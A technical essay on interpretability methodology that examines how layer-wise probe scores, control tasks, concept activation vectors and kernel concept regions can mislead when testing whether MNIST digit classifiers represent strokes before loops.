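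The defender could also define a concept's complexity as the number of layers a given network needs to compute it. Simple concepts would then come before complex ones by definition, as they do with the score that Fel and colleagues use, so finding that order in a network would not be a discovery. The order would also differ between networks. With 5 by 5 filters in the first layer, the stroke, the crossing and the loop would each need only one layer.

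## What a probe score at one layer can and cannot show

Supporters of all three views cite the same kind of curve, a plot of probe score against depth. To make one, a researcher labels some images, freezes the network, trains a separate probe on each layer's activations, tests the probes on new images, and compares the scores across layers. Any of these steps can produce a false ordering of concepts across layers or hide a real one.

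### Labels and test images

A small change to the labels can greatly change a probe's score. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes linear probes on a network trained on records of Othello, a board game played with black and white pieces. Probes that had to tell black pieces from white ones were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, while probes that had to tell "my" pieces from "your" pieces were right 99 per cent of the time at the fourth of seven layers. The network did represent the board linearly, but not in the terms that the researchers tried first. A low loop score could likewise mean that the network represents loops by a different definition from the researcher's, for example one that counts a 4 with a nearly closed top as looped.

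A probe's accuracy also depends on how common the concept is. If a researcher labels loops by digit, about 39 per cent of MNIST images have one, so a probe that always predicts "no loop" is right 61 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of images contain a horizontal stroke under some broad definition, a probe that always predicts "stroke" is right 90 per cent of the time. Strokes would then seem much easier to decode than loops, though neither probe has learned anything. Using equal numbers of positive and negative images removes this problem. So does using AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

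The test images should also come from individuals that were not seen in training. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes for sex to a vision transformer trained to recognise individual gorillas. The probes reached an AUROC of 1.00 on the training photographs, but the best layer reached 0.91 on gorillas that neither the network nor the probes had seen. If the test had used new photographs of the same gorillas, a probe could have done well by recognising each animal. MNIST keeps the writers of its training and test images separate, but a researcher who splits the test images again to fit probes probably loses that separation.

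### Cutting a layer down to size

Feeding a whole layer to a probe often isn't practical. Alain and Bengio note that the first layers of Inception v3 produce a few million numbers per image, so a single probe can take gigabytes of storage. They therefore pooled each of ResNet-50's activation maps to one number and used only a random subset of Inception v3's activations.

Pooling can produce an order from simple to compound by itself, because it keeps how strongly each feature occurs but not where. Suppose an early layer detects arcs. After pooling, a ring gives the probe the same numbers as four arcs that bulge the wrong way, so the probe can't use the arrangement that makes a ring. A later layer with a unit dedicated to rings loses nothing, since one strong value is enough. Loops then seem to appear late, although a probe with access to positions might have decoded them from the early layer.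 (There are exceptions, such as the ten corner filters that count holes by adding up their maps.)

Pooling also changes which layers are wide, which matters because a linear probe is more powerful in a wide layer than in a narrow one. By Alain and Bengio's figures for ResNet-50, blocks 4 to 7 each produce 28 × 28 × 512 = 401,408 numbers per image, and the last three blocks each produce 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352. After pooling, the counts are 512 and 2,048.

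### 400 images in 2,304 dimensions

Suppose a researcher has 400 training images and wants to compare a convolutional layer of 64 maps, each 6 by 6, with a fully connected layer of 128 units. The convolutional layer gives 2,304 activations per image. A linear probe on that layer has 2,305 adjustable numbers (one weight per activation, plus the offset) and has to satisfy only 400 equations, one per image. It can therefore fit any labels perfectly, even ones assigned by coin toss, unless the images' activations happen to line up in some special way.

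In the 128-unit layer, the probe has only 129 adjustable numbers. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 how many labellings a flat boundary can still produce. His theorem assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on up to the number of dimensions. For $N$ points in $d$ dimensions, the number of labellings is

$$C(N, d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

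The proof adds one point at a time. Every labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways only if some boundary that produces it can pass exactly through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Boundaries forced through a fixed point have one dimension less to work with, so

$$C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d-1)$$

and the formula follows by repeating this step, much as in Pascal's triangle.

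The share of all $2^N$ labellings that a linear probe can fit equals the chance of getting at most $d$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin.

| Training images | Share of labellings that fit in 128 dimensions | Share that fit in 2,304 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 129 | All | All |
| 258 | Half | All |
| 300 | Under 1 per cent | All |
| 400 | About one in three trillion | All |
| 4,610 | Practically none | Half |

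A perfect score on 400 training images is therefore strong evidence of a real pattern in the 128-unit layer but no evidence of one in the wider layer. Width can also raise or lower the score on unseen images, because a wide layer lets the probe combine many weak cues but also fit accidents of the training set. In a wide layer, many boundaries separate the training images perfectly, and settings such as the penalty on large weights determine which one the probe learns. Settings that suit one layer may not suit another.

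Research on image networks usually fits probes with fewer images than there are numbers representing each image. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) fitted concept vectors with 60 concept images and 60 random ones, while the layers they used in ResNet50 had an average of 341,197 numbers per image. They found that accuracy stayed high with more than 60 images per concept, and recommend at least that many.

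Such scores can still be informative. When Nolting and colleagues trained their probes on one photograph of each of 46 gorillas, the probes could have fitted any labelling using the 768 activations, yet the probes on middle and late layers still separated the sexes well among unseen animals. Real activations also aren't in general position. The activations for photographs of one gorilla probably lie so close together that the full training set behaves more like 46 points than like thousands, which would explain the perfect training score.

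A researcher can reduce the imbalance by projecting every layer to the same number of dimensions, or by repeating the comparison with increasingly large training sets. If the probe scores for loops overtake those for strokes only when the training set is small, the probe is probably causing that order.

### Pixels and an untrained copy

Running the same probe on raw pixels, as layer zero, helps separate what the network does from what the images already contain. If strokes are easier to decode from pixels than loops are, their probe scores will tend to cross any threshold at an earlier layer, whatever the network does.

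Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, found this pattern in a language model, but over training time instead of depth. The study probed for four properties: morally loaded words, sentiment, moral meaning that depends on a combination of words, and grammatical order. A classifier that saw only which words a sentence contains, without using the model, scored 0.86, 0.80, 0.63 and 0.59 on them, respectively. Probes on the model reached an average accuracy of 0.70 after 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 6,000 training steps, so the properties that were easier to read from the words reached it earlier. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the order in which probes begin to succeed can't distinguish a compositional property from one that is just harder to read from the words.

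A transfer test gave better evidence. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe for combined moral meaning on three kinds of sentence and tested it on a fourth, which shared almost none of the words that could give away the label. The probe was right 84.8 per cent of the time, against 59.8 per cent for the words-only classifier. An equivalent test for loops would train a probe on 6s and 0s against 5s and 1s, then test it on 9s against 7s. A probe that had learned only where the ink falls in a 6 should fail.

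The second baseline is a copy of the network with random weights. It is necessary because class probes improved with depth even in Alain and Bengio's untrained MNIST network. The copy has the same number of activations at each layer as the trained network, so it also controls for much of the effect of width. If training started from an already trained network, that earlier network is the right comparison. Nolting and colleagues found that sex was about as decodable before the gorilla training as after it, so this training hadn't created the concept.

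Subtracting an untrained network's probe score from a trained network's can also mislead. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compares a language network called ELMo with an untrained version on labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. A linear probe scored 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 per cent on the untrained network, so judged by accuracy, training seems to have added almost nothing.

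### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang suspected that the two probes reached similar scores by different routes. A probe can label parts of speech either by using what the layer represents about grammar or by recognising each word and memorising its usual label. To measure the second ability, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 options and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising. Its selectivity is

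$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Layer | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A part-of-speech probe is more accurate on ELMo's first layer but more selective on its second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses the word's identity to guess its part of speech. If so, the higher accuracy doesn't show that the first layer represents parts of speech better.

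More flexible probes memorise more. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 per cent on ELMo's first layer and 92.8 on the random labels, a selectivity of only 4.5. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten raised the selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy. The same caution applies to probes with curved boundaries, such as the kernel probes that the CAR method uses on digits.

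Images have no obvious counterpart to words. If each digit image got its own random label, the labels would not carry over to other images, so every probe would score at chance on the test set. A useful control needs something that recurs across images. One choice is random groups of digit classes, like the 209 rivals to the loop group.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on language models to predict whether a hidden state taken from a chain of reasoning will succeed when inserted elsewhere. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by working out a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control in all 50 cases at the layers the paper focuses on.

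For digits, a researcher could label loops by hand and then shuffle the labels among images of the same digit. If one 2 in five has a loop, one in five will still be labelled as having a loop after the shuffle, but usually not the same ones. A probe that only recognises the digit would score about the same on both sets of labels, so a clearly higher score on the true labels would come from information about which images of a digit have loops.

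Two papers question selectivity as a measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make an unnatural task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, and the best model for that task only memorises labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. It therefore appeared to be the least selective probe in the paper, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that a representation can't contain the information for a random task, and that the probe alone must therefore produce the score.

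That assumption fails for random groups of digit classes, which all become easy to decode as the classes separate. These groups are still a good control for testing whether the loop is special, but they don't measure memorisation.

Low selectivity is therefore best treated as inconclusive, as it is in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring instead how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the probe learns from the labels sent so far and predicts the next batch, so good predictions save bits. If a probe learns to detect loops from 50 images at one layer but needs 5,000 at another, the labels take fewer bits to send using the first layer, even if both probes end at 98 per cent accuracy.

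### Fitting the probe again

A concept vector depends on which random images the researcher chose for comparison. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) measured this dependence in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. They kept the concept images fixed, drew $N$ random images, fitted a vector, and repeated this 50 times for values of $N$ from 10 to 300. The variability, measured as the sum of the variances of the vector's components, fell roughly as $1/N$, so doubling the number of random images roughly halves it. They proved this for logistic regression, under assumptions about the activations that they consider mild, and confirmed it on images, text, tables and combined image-text models.

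The result has two limits for comparing layers. Adding random images reduces only the variance that comes from those images, so if the 30 pictures of loops are badly chosen, more random images will only give a more precise estimate of a poor direction. The variance at a given $N$ also depends on the layer, so the same 100 random images can give a steady vector in one layer and a noisy one in another.

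Kim and colleagues summarise a class by the share of its images with positive sensitivity. Wenkmann and Garreau found that in many settings the variance of this share fell at first and then levelled off, so the share often doesn't settle. The share depends only on the sign of each image's sensitivity, so images with sensitivity close to zero keep flipping between positive and negative however precise the vector becomes. Averaging over $s$ independent runs reduces the variance as $1/s$, so many modest runs reduce it better than one large run.

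Concept vectors with similar scores can also point in different directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues fitted the usual kind of concept vector against 30 different random sets. In ResNet50, the vectors' accuracy averaged 0.87, but the average cosine between two vectors for the same concept and layer was 0.40, an angle of about 66 degrees. Their faster method, which takes the direction from the overall average to the average of the concept images, scored 0.89 with an average cosine of 0.82.

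### When every layer scores high

On clean digits, probes for both strokes and loops may score above 95 per cent from the first layer onwards, leaving no order to see. Reblitz-Richardson proposes measuring how much random noise each probe can withstand. For layer $k$, with $A$ for the accuracy of the already trained probe, the critical noise is

$$\sigma_k^* = \min\{\sigma : A(h_k + \varepsilon) < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

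where $\varepsilon$ is noise of size $\sigma$ added to every activation. Reblitz-Richardson tries a short list of sizes, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and calls a layer fragile if a small one is enough.

For a linear probe, critical noise reflects how far images lie from the decision boundary. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ moves a correctly classified image at distance $m$ to the wrong side with probability $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the probe classifies every image correctly and all of them lie at distance $m$, its accuracy falls to 0.6 at $\sigma \approx 3.9m$, which is the critical noise. Two layers with perfect scores and distances of 1 and 3 would therefore have critical noise of about 3.9 and 11.8.

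But distances depend on the scale of the activations. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by eight also multiplies its critical noise by eight, though nothing about the concept has changed. Scale had this effect in OLMo-2 1B, the language model in the main experiments. Probe accuracy for morally loaded words reached about 95 per cent by step 4,000 and stayed there, while the average critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7 by step 36,000. Late layers also seemed 7 to 15 times as robust as early ones for much of training, but their activations were about eight times as large. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to the same size, critical noise no longer fell over time (it went from 13.8 to 15.0), and the late layers' advantage shrank to about twofold. The paper doesn't claim that this remaining advantage is real.

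Comparisons within a layer held up better. Three copies of the model, trained further on one each of moral tales, slogans such as "Stealing is wrong" and ordinary text, had nearly the same probe accuracy, but the copy trained on slogans was the most fragile. Rescaling removed about two thirds of the gap in fragility, and the interval for the remaining difference between slogans and tales only just excluded zero. The evidence so far comes from one family of language models. For digits, critical noise could rank layers that all score 97 per cent, if the researcher rescales them first.

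### Choosing the onset layer

To say that strokes come before loops, a researcher has to pick a single layer from each concept's accuracy curve. Thresholds vary even within one paper. Reblitz-Richardson defines the onset layer as the first with an accuracy of at least 0.6, but uses a threshold of 0.70 to find the training step at which a property emerges.

The following scores are invented, to show how much the rule matters.

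| Concept | Pixels | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | .93 | .97 | .97 | .95 |
| Loop | .85 | .92 | .97 | .99 |

The loop appears one layer after the stroke, two layers after it, or in the same layer, depending on which rule is applied to the same eight scores. If the rule is to pick the first layer that scores above .90, the stroke is already present in the pixels and the loop appears in layer 1. If the rule is to pick the first layer that scores within .01 of the peak, the stroke appears in layer 1 and the loop in layer 3. If the rule is to pick the layer with the largest gain over the previous one, both appear in layer 1, where the stroke gains .04 and the loop .07.

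The layer where a concept first appears also depends on the threshold. At .80 instead of .90, both concepts count as present in the pixels. At .98, the loop first appears in layer 3 and the stroke never does. The layer with the largest gain depends on how the gain is measured. The loop probe's error rate falls from 15 per cent in the pixels to 8 in layer 1, 3 in layer 2 and 1 in layer 3. The largest drop in percentage points is at layer 1, but the largest proportional drop, two thirds, is at layer 3.

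The result can then depend on noise. If the scores come from 1,000 test images, the loop score at layer 2 misses the "within .01" rule by only ten images, and the standard error of a score of .97 is about half a percentage point. A second set of test images could easily move the onset by a layer. And if an untrained copy of the network also scored .92 for loops in layer 1, the gain there would not come from training.

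The three rules answer different questions, so none of them is wrong. They identify where a concept is represented well enough to use, where that representation stops improving, and where the network helps most. But a researcher who chooses a rule after seeing the curves can usually find one that gives the expected order. The order is much more convincing if it holds under several rules chosen in advance. Lee and colleagues' definition of a linear representation similarly requires researchers to specify the network, the layer, the concept, the set of images and the tolerable error.

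### Scores that peak before the last layer

The invented stroke score falls at layer 3, and real scores often fall in the same way. Lee and colleagues list studies of language models in which linear probes work best in the middle layers. In a 28-layer model, probes for properties such as truthfulness and refusal were most effective at layer 15, and sentiment probes peak in middle layers and then decline. Image networks can behave similarly. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the early and middle blocks of ResNet50 were more likely to learn textures than the last block. The texture "wave" fell from first in the first block to 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout.

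The layer where a probe scores best isn't necessarily the layer where the concept most affects the output. Testing that effect requires an intervention. Nolting and colleagues added the sex direction to the activations of gorilla photographs. At a moderate strength, this switched 24 per cent of the photographs from matching a gorilla of the same sex to matching one of the opposite sex, compared with fewer than 4 per cent for random directions. The intervention had a meaningful effect only from the middle layers onwards, although probes could read the animals' sex in earlier layers.

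Lee and colleagues consider it an open problem why linear readability so often peaks before the last layer. Existing theory suggests a peak at the last layer, because it shows that training encourages linear structure there, but the proofs don't cover earlier layers. Class separation could explain a decline for concepts that the answer doesn't depend on, such as the stroke a writer adds to a 7. It explains the decline for sentiment less clearly, because sentiment helps a language model predict the next word. The sex and age of gorillas were exceptions to this decline, and became more decodable towards the later layers. Lee and colleagues cite one proposed explanation for why middle layers often give better representations, but they find none for why linear structure in particular should be clearest there.

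## What experiments on digit classifiers have found, and how far they reach

To test directly whether digit classifiers represent simple concepts in earlier layers than compound ones, researchers could fit probes for strokes, crossings and loops at every layer and compare the layers where each probe first succeeds. In two studies that came close to this test, researchers fitted probes for shape concepts at successive layers of small MNIST networks, and the probes became more accurate with depth. But each study's main result is an average over all its concepts, so it can't show whether the networks represent strokes in earlier layers than loops.

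### Loops, lines and curves in a small network

In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) trained a network with two convolutional layers to recognise MNIST digits. The layers have 16 and 32 filters of 5 by 5 pixels, and each layer is followed by 2 by 2 pooling. Fully connected layers then reduce the activations to 10 units and then to 5, before the ten digit outputs. Each image therefore has 2,304 activations after the first pooling step, 512 after the second, and 5 just before the output.

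They chose four concepts: loop, vertical line, horizontal line, and curvature, which covers any segment that is not straight. For each concept they used 200 training images with it and 200 without it, fitted probes to the activations of several hidden layers, and tested the probes on a balanced set of 100 images from the MNIST test collection. They repeated this ten times with different images. For a probe with a true accuracy of 90 per cent, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 3 percentage points in one run and about 1 point when averaged over ten.

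At each layer, the experiments compared a linear probe with a kernel probe, whose decision boundary can curve. The argument for curved boundaries uses an imaginary classifier of tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Suppose the four animals form tight clusters at the corners of a square, with tigers diagonally opposite zebras. Tigers and zebras both have stripes, but no straight line can separate two opposite corners from the other two. The best line for "stripes" cuts off a single corner and gets three of the four right.

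A kernel probe works with closeness instead of direction. The usual measure is

$$\kappa(h, h') = e^{-\gamma^2 \lVert h - h' \rVert^2}$$

which is 1 when two images have the same activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The number $\gamma$ sets how quickly it falls. The concept density at a point $h$ is the average closeness to the images with the concept, minus the average closeness to those without it:

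$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h_n^{+}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h_n^{-})$$

In the animal example, let the square have sides of length 2 and let $\gamma = 1$. Half of the striped images are at distance 0 from the tiger corner and half are at distance $2\sqrt{2}$, so their average closeness is about 0.50. All the images without stripes are at distance 2, where closeness is about 0.02. The density is therefore 0.48 at the tiger and zebra corners and −0.48 at the other two, so its sign is correct at all four corners. The probe that Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted, a support vector classifier, refines this method by learning a separate weight for each training image. They call the part of the space where the probe answers yes a concept activation region, or CAR.

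The kernel probes were substantially more accurate than the linear ones, and the gap was widest in the deepest layers. The kernel probes' accuracy seemed to increase with depth, which Crabbé and van der Schaar call consistent with Alain and Bengio's class probes. In an appendix, they conclude that one cannot reliably describe the shallow layers in terms of these concepts.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A probe trained on 400 images may score low only because that is too few to find the right weights. With a first layer of corner filters, for example, a linear probe can count the holes in a one-piece digit exactly, but it might not find the necessary weights from so few examples.

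The appendix also plots accuracy separately for each of the four concepts. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude from these plots only that the kernel probe does better than the linear one on every concept. They don't say which concept becomes decodable first, and their labels would make such a claim hard to support.

### Labels that follow the digit

All four concepts are class-defined, so an image's labels depend only on which digit it shows. Three of them sort the digits as follows.

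| Digits | Loop | Vertical line | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3, 5 | No | No | Yes |
| 1, 4, 7 | No | Yes | No |

The labels for "vertical line" and "curvature" are exact opposites, because the digits with a vertical line (1, 4 and 7) are the ones without curvature. A probe for either concept has to separate 1s, 4s and 7s from the other digits. Swapping the positive and negative images changes the sign of the probe's output but not its accuracy. Apart from random variation, the two concepts must therefore have the same score at every layer of any network, so no experiment with these labels could find that one appears before the other.

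Another of the paper's experiments unintentionally confirms this. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a self-explaining network, which forms its own concepts during training, and calculated how the relevance of each of its five concepts correlated with the density of each human concept.

| Concept formed by the network | Correlation with vertical line | Correlation with curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.12 | 0.11 |
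| 2 | 0.71 | −0.69 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −0.14 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The two columns are almost mirror images, as they should be if exchanging the two sets of images reverses the sign of the density. (They don't match exactly because the researchers sampled images separately for each concept.)

Loop and curvature also overlap heavily, since their labels differ only for 3 and 5. If a layer encoded curvature perfectly and nothing else, a probe could still score 80 per cent on a loop test with equal numbers of each digit. It would classify all the looped images correctly and get only the 3s and 5s wrong, which make up two fifths of the images without loops. Across the ten digits, the two sets of labels have a correlation of 0.65. Crabbé and van der Schaar measured which pixels mattered most to each concept, and found that the results for loop and curvature had a correlation of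 0.71. They attribute this to both concepts occurring in curved symbols, but labels that agree on eight digits out of ten would produce much the same figure.

The loop labels also lower the score of a probe that detects actual loops. Every 2 is labelled as looped, although many people write a 2 without a loop at its foot, and no 4 is labelled as looped, even if its top is closed. One in five images labelled as looped is a 2, so if three-quarters of 2s had no loop, the probe would miss 15 per cent of those images. Even if it made no other mistakes, it would score 92.5 per cent, while a probe that recognised digits could score 100.

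Crabbé and van der Schaar checked their probes with a permutation test, which compares a probe's accuracy on the real concept labels with its accuracy on many shuffled versions. All the MNIST probes passed at the 5 per cent level. Since the digit determines the labels, passing shows that the activations carry some information about which digit is in the image. A stricter test would use other groupings of the digits as controls. There are 125 other ways to split the digits five against five, as the loop concept does, and 119 other ways to split them three against seven, as the vertical-line concept does.

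Crabbé and van der Schaar also measured the share of each digit's test images that fell inside each concept's region in the layer just before the output. This share had a correlation of 1.00 with the share that should have the concept according to the labels. The correlation was only 0.60 for the sensitivity scores of Kim and colleagues, which, for instance, failed to connect the digit 2 with curvature. Crabbé and van der Schaar see this as a weakness of the sensitivity scores. But a sensitivity score measures whether the network's answer depends on a concept, not whether the digit has it, and the network may well recognise 2s without relying much on curvature.

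A network also needs to detect much more than these four concepts to recognise digits. The three concepts in the first table divide the digits into only three groups, and a yes-or-no label for horizontal lines can split each group at most once, giving at most six groups. With equal numbers of each digit, someone who knew only the four labels for an image could name the digit correctly at most 60 per cent of the time. Digit networks get about 99 per cent right, so they must rely mostly on other features to tell a 6 from an 8 or a 0.

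### Ten clusters in five dimensions

Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute the gap between linear and kernel probes in the deepest layers, where linear probes do worse, to those layers having fewer activations. They cite Cover's theorem on how many labellings a flat boundary can produce. With 400 training images, a linear probe can fit almost any labels in the layers with 2,304 or 512 activations, but not in those with 10 or 5.

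The digit clusters add a second reason. If the network has drawn the images of each digit close together, a concept probe has to split ten clusters into two groups. With nine or more dimensions, a flat boundary can make every possible split, as long as the clusters' centres are affinely independent. With five dimensions, Cover's formula gives the number of ways to label ten points in general position as

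$$C(10, 5) = 2\,(1 + 9 + 36 + 84 + 126 + 126) = 764$$

out of 1,024. About a quarter of all groups of digits are therefore out of reach of a linear probe in the 5-unit layer, however well the network separates the digits themselves. The loop group may or may not be among them.

A kernel probe doesn't have this problem. If the images of each digit lie close together and far from those of other digits, the probe can draw a region around each cluster and assign any group of digits to the concept. That makes it better at detecting class-defined concepts in a deep layer. But its rising accuracy is weak evidence about loops, because tighter digit clusters raise its accuracy for any grouping of digits.

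The gap between the two kinds of probe may also depend on this layer having only 5 units. A demonstration in the code that Crabbé published with the paper uses 42. In 42 dimensions, ten centres are almost certainly affinely independent, so a linear probe could separate any group of them from the rest, and much of its disadvantage might disappear.

The fully connected layers may also be unable to build compound concepts from simple ones. Both convolutional layers set negative values to zero, but Crabbé and van der Schaar list no such step for the fully connected layers. If there is none, the 10-unit and 5-unit layers only compute weighted sums of the 512 activations before them, so they cannot make any concept linearly decodable that wasn't already. The network would then have to build a loop from strokes by the second pooling step.

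### A pilot study with three layers

Bíla and Farkaš (2025), in *In Search of Meaning*, applied the CAR method to every layer of three-layer convolutional networks trained on MNIST, again with four visual concepts. To add a comparison that the earlier study lacked, they also clustered the images by their activations at each layer, repeatedly merging the nearest groups without fixing the number of clusters in advance. They then fitted kernel probes to predict membership of each cluster, as if it were a concept, and averaged the accuracy separately over all clusters and over all concepts.

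Both averages rose in layers closer to the output. The cluster probes were more accurate than the concept probes, as expected, because clustering groups images that lie close together, while images that share a concept may be scattered across the space.

The clusters serve as a rough control. They aren't named or defined in terms of parts, yet their score still rises with depth, so that rise doesn't require a hierarchy of strokes and loops. But the comparison is looser than it would be with fixed groups of digits, because Bíla and Farkaš clustered each layer afresh. The third layer's clusters are different sets of images from the first layer's, so the rising score shows that deeper layers have better-defined groups, not that any one group becomes easier to decode.

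Bíla and Farkaš favour manifold disentanglement as the explanation for the rise, the idea that images of different digits start out tangled together and become separated on the way to the output. They conclude that concepts belonging to particular digits gradually unfold along with those digits. This explanation is close to the class-separation view and does not involve simple concepts combining into compound ones. Bíla and Farkaš present the results as a pilot and plan to move on to more complex collections of colour images.

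### Drawn shapes instead of digits

Probing for shapes that appear without a digit would remove much of the trouble with labels. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, made a suitable set of images while studying whether networks obey logical rules about concepts. They drew six shapes on a canvas of 112 by 112 pixels and shrank them to the MNIST size of 28 by 28, with smoothed edges. They made 1,500 images of each shape and set aside 15 per cent for testing.

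| Shape | What varies between drawings | Also counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Line | Length, 8 to 18 pixels | |
| Right angle | Length, 6 to 10 pixels; angle, 80 to 100 degrees | Line |
| Crossing | Length, 6 to 10 pixels; angle, 80 to 100 degrees | Right angle, line |
| Curve | Arc, 60 to 120 degrees | |
| Semicircle | Arc of 150, 180 or 300 degrees | Curve |
| Circle | Radius, 4 to 12 pixels; from squashed to stretched | Semicircle, curve |

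They also rotated the shapes in steps of 20 degrees, up to 160, and moved them by up to 5 pixels in each direction. This removes several easy cues found in MNIST, where most loops of 9s fall in roughly the same part of the frame. The semicircles that span 300 degrees are particularly useful because they are rings with a gap, so a probe can separate them from circles only by using information about whether the ring closes.

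The set looks close to ideal for comparing onset layers, but it has some defects that an experimenter would need to fix. The frame extends 14 pixels from its centre, so a circle of radius 12 runs off the edge when it is shifted by 2.5 pixels, and one of radius 10 does when it is shifted by 5. If the drawings follow the listed settings, about a third of the radius and position combinations for round circles produce an open arc that is still labelled "circle". The settings also allow only 3 × 9 × 25 = 675 different semicircles, so unless the 1,500 drawings vary in some other way, such as thickness, some of the test images are copies of training images.

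The labels also bring back an earlier problem. Semicircles and circles count as curves, while right angles and crossings count as lines, so "curve" covers three of the six shapes and "line" covers the other three. The two are opposite labels for the same split, like "vertical line" and "curvature" in the CAR study, so a researcher who used only the drawings could not find that lines appear before curves. The researcher could still compare lines with crossings or circles. But a line probe only has to separate two groups of shapes, while a crossing probe also has to distinguish crossings from right angles. The broader concept is therefore likely to be easier to detect at any depth, however the network represents shapes.

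The amount of ink is another shortcut. A circle of radius 8 has about 50 pixels of ink, while the longest straight line has 18. Total ink is the sum of an image's pixels, so a linear probe on the raw image could separate many circles from lines without detecting roundness. An experimenter could match the amount of ink across shapes, and should in any case run the probes on the raw pixels too.

Even when the shapes are drawn separately, they aren't completely independent of the digit classes. A network trained on digits will probably respond to a circle much as it does to a 0, and to an upright line much as it does to a 1. The network may therefore separate circles from upright lines near its output because it separates 0s from 1s there. The rotations help, since a horizontal line doesn't look like any digit.

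Dankworth and colleagues fitted linear probes for the six concepts at up to three layers of each of five networks, including LeNet-5, the much deeper VGG-16 and a vision transformer. They trained five probes per concept and averaged the weights. They mixed some original digits into the concept images so that the probes would work on digits. If those digits got their concept labels from their class, drawing separate shapes loses part of its benefit.

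They report the probes' performance to check that the probes are accurate, which their method requires, and do not set out to compare depths. They take as background the idea that simple visual concepts may appear mostly in earlier layers and fade in later ones. They use this idea when choosing which layers to probe but don't test it.

Their work also shows how little researchers agree on what the digits contain. In their rules, an image with a circle must be a 0, 6, 8 or 9, whereas Crabbé and van der Schaar also count every 2 as looped. Even with six concepts, the rules don't distinguish 0, 6 and 9. A 6 and a 9 both require a curve and a circle, and a 0 requires a circle, which already counts as a curve. A 6 differs from a 9 in the position of its loop, but none of the six concepts describes position.

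### What one unit can see

Suppose an experimenter had good labels and a digit network like that of Crabbé and van der Schaar. The network's size would still limit what the result could mean, and receptive fields show how. Write $r$ for the width of a unit's receptive field and $j$ for the number of pixels between the fields of neighbouring units, both of which are 1 for the pixels themselves. A step with a window of width $f$ that moves $s$ positions at a time changes them to

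$$r_{\text{new}} = r + (f - 1)\,j, \qquad j_{\text{new}} = s\,j$$

The convolutions here have $f = 5$ and $s = 1$, and the pooling steps have $f = 2$ and $s = 2$.

| Step | Activations per image | Receptive field (pixels across) | Distance between neighbours (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 28 × 28 = 784 | 1 | 1 |
| First convolution | 16 × 24 × 24 = 9,216 | 5 | 1 |
| First pooling | 16 × 12 × 12 = 2,304 | 6 | 2 |
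| Second convolution | 32 × 8 × 8 = 2,048 | 14 | 2 |
| Second pooling | 32 × 4 × 4 = 512 | 16 | 4 |
| Fully connected layers | 10, then 5 | Whole image | |

A unit in the first convolution covers 5 by 5 pixels, which is enough for a piece of stroke, a corner, a crossing of thin lines or a slightly bent arc, but too small for almost any loop. A unit in the second convolution covers 14 by 14 pixels, so the loop of a typical 9, which is perhaps 10 pixels tall, fits easily. After the second pooling step, the units' fields are 16 pixels wide and 4 pixels apart, so a loop up to 13 pixels across always fits within at least one of them, wherever it is in the frame.

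However, no convolutional unit covers the whole of a large 0, since MNIST digits can be up to 20 pixels tall. If a unit covers the top 16 rows of such a 0, its input is an arch with long sides, and it would respond in the same way to a 0 with a gap at the bottom. The fully connected layers are the first whose units can detect whether the whole ring is closed.

If the network uses units dedicated to loops, a unit for the loop in a 9 can appear in the second convolution, but one for the loop in a tall 0 can't appear before the layer with ten units. There is then no single layer where loops are first represented in this network, and a probe trained on 0s, 6s, 8s and 9s together averages over both cases. Reporting results separately by digit or loop size would avoid this.

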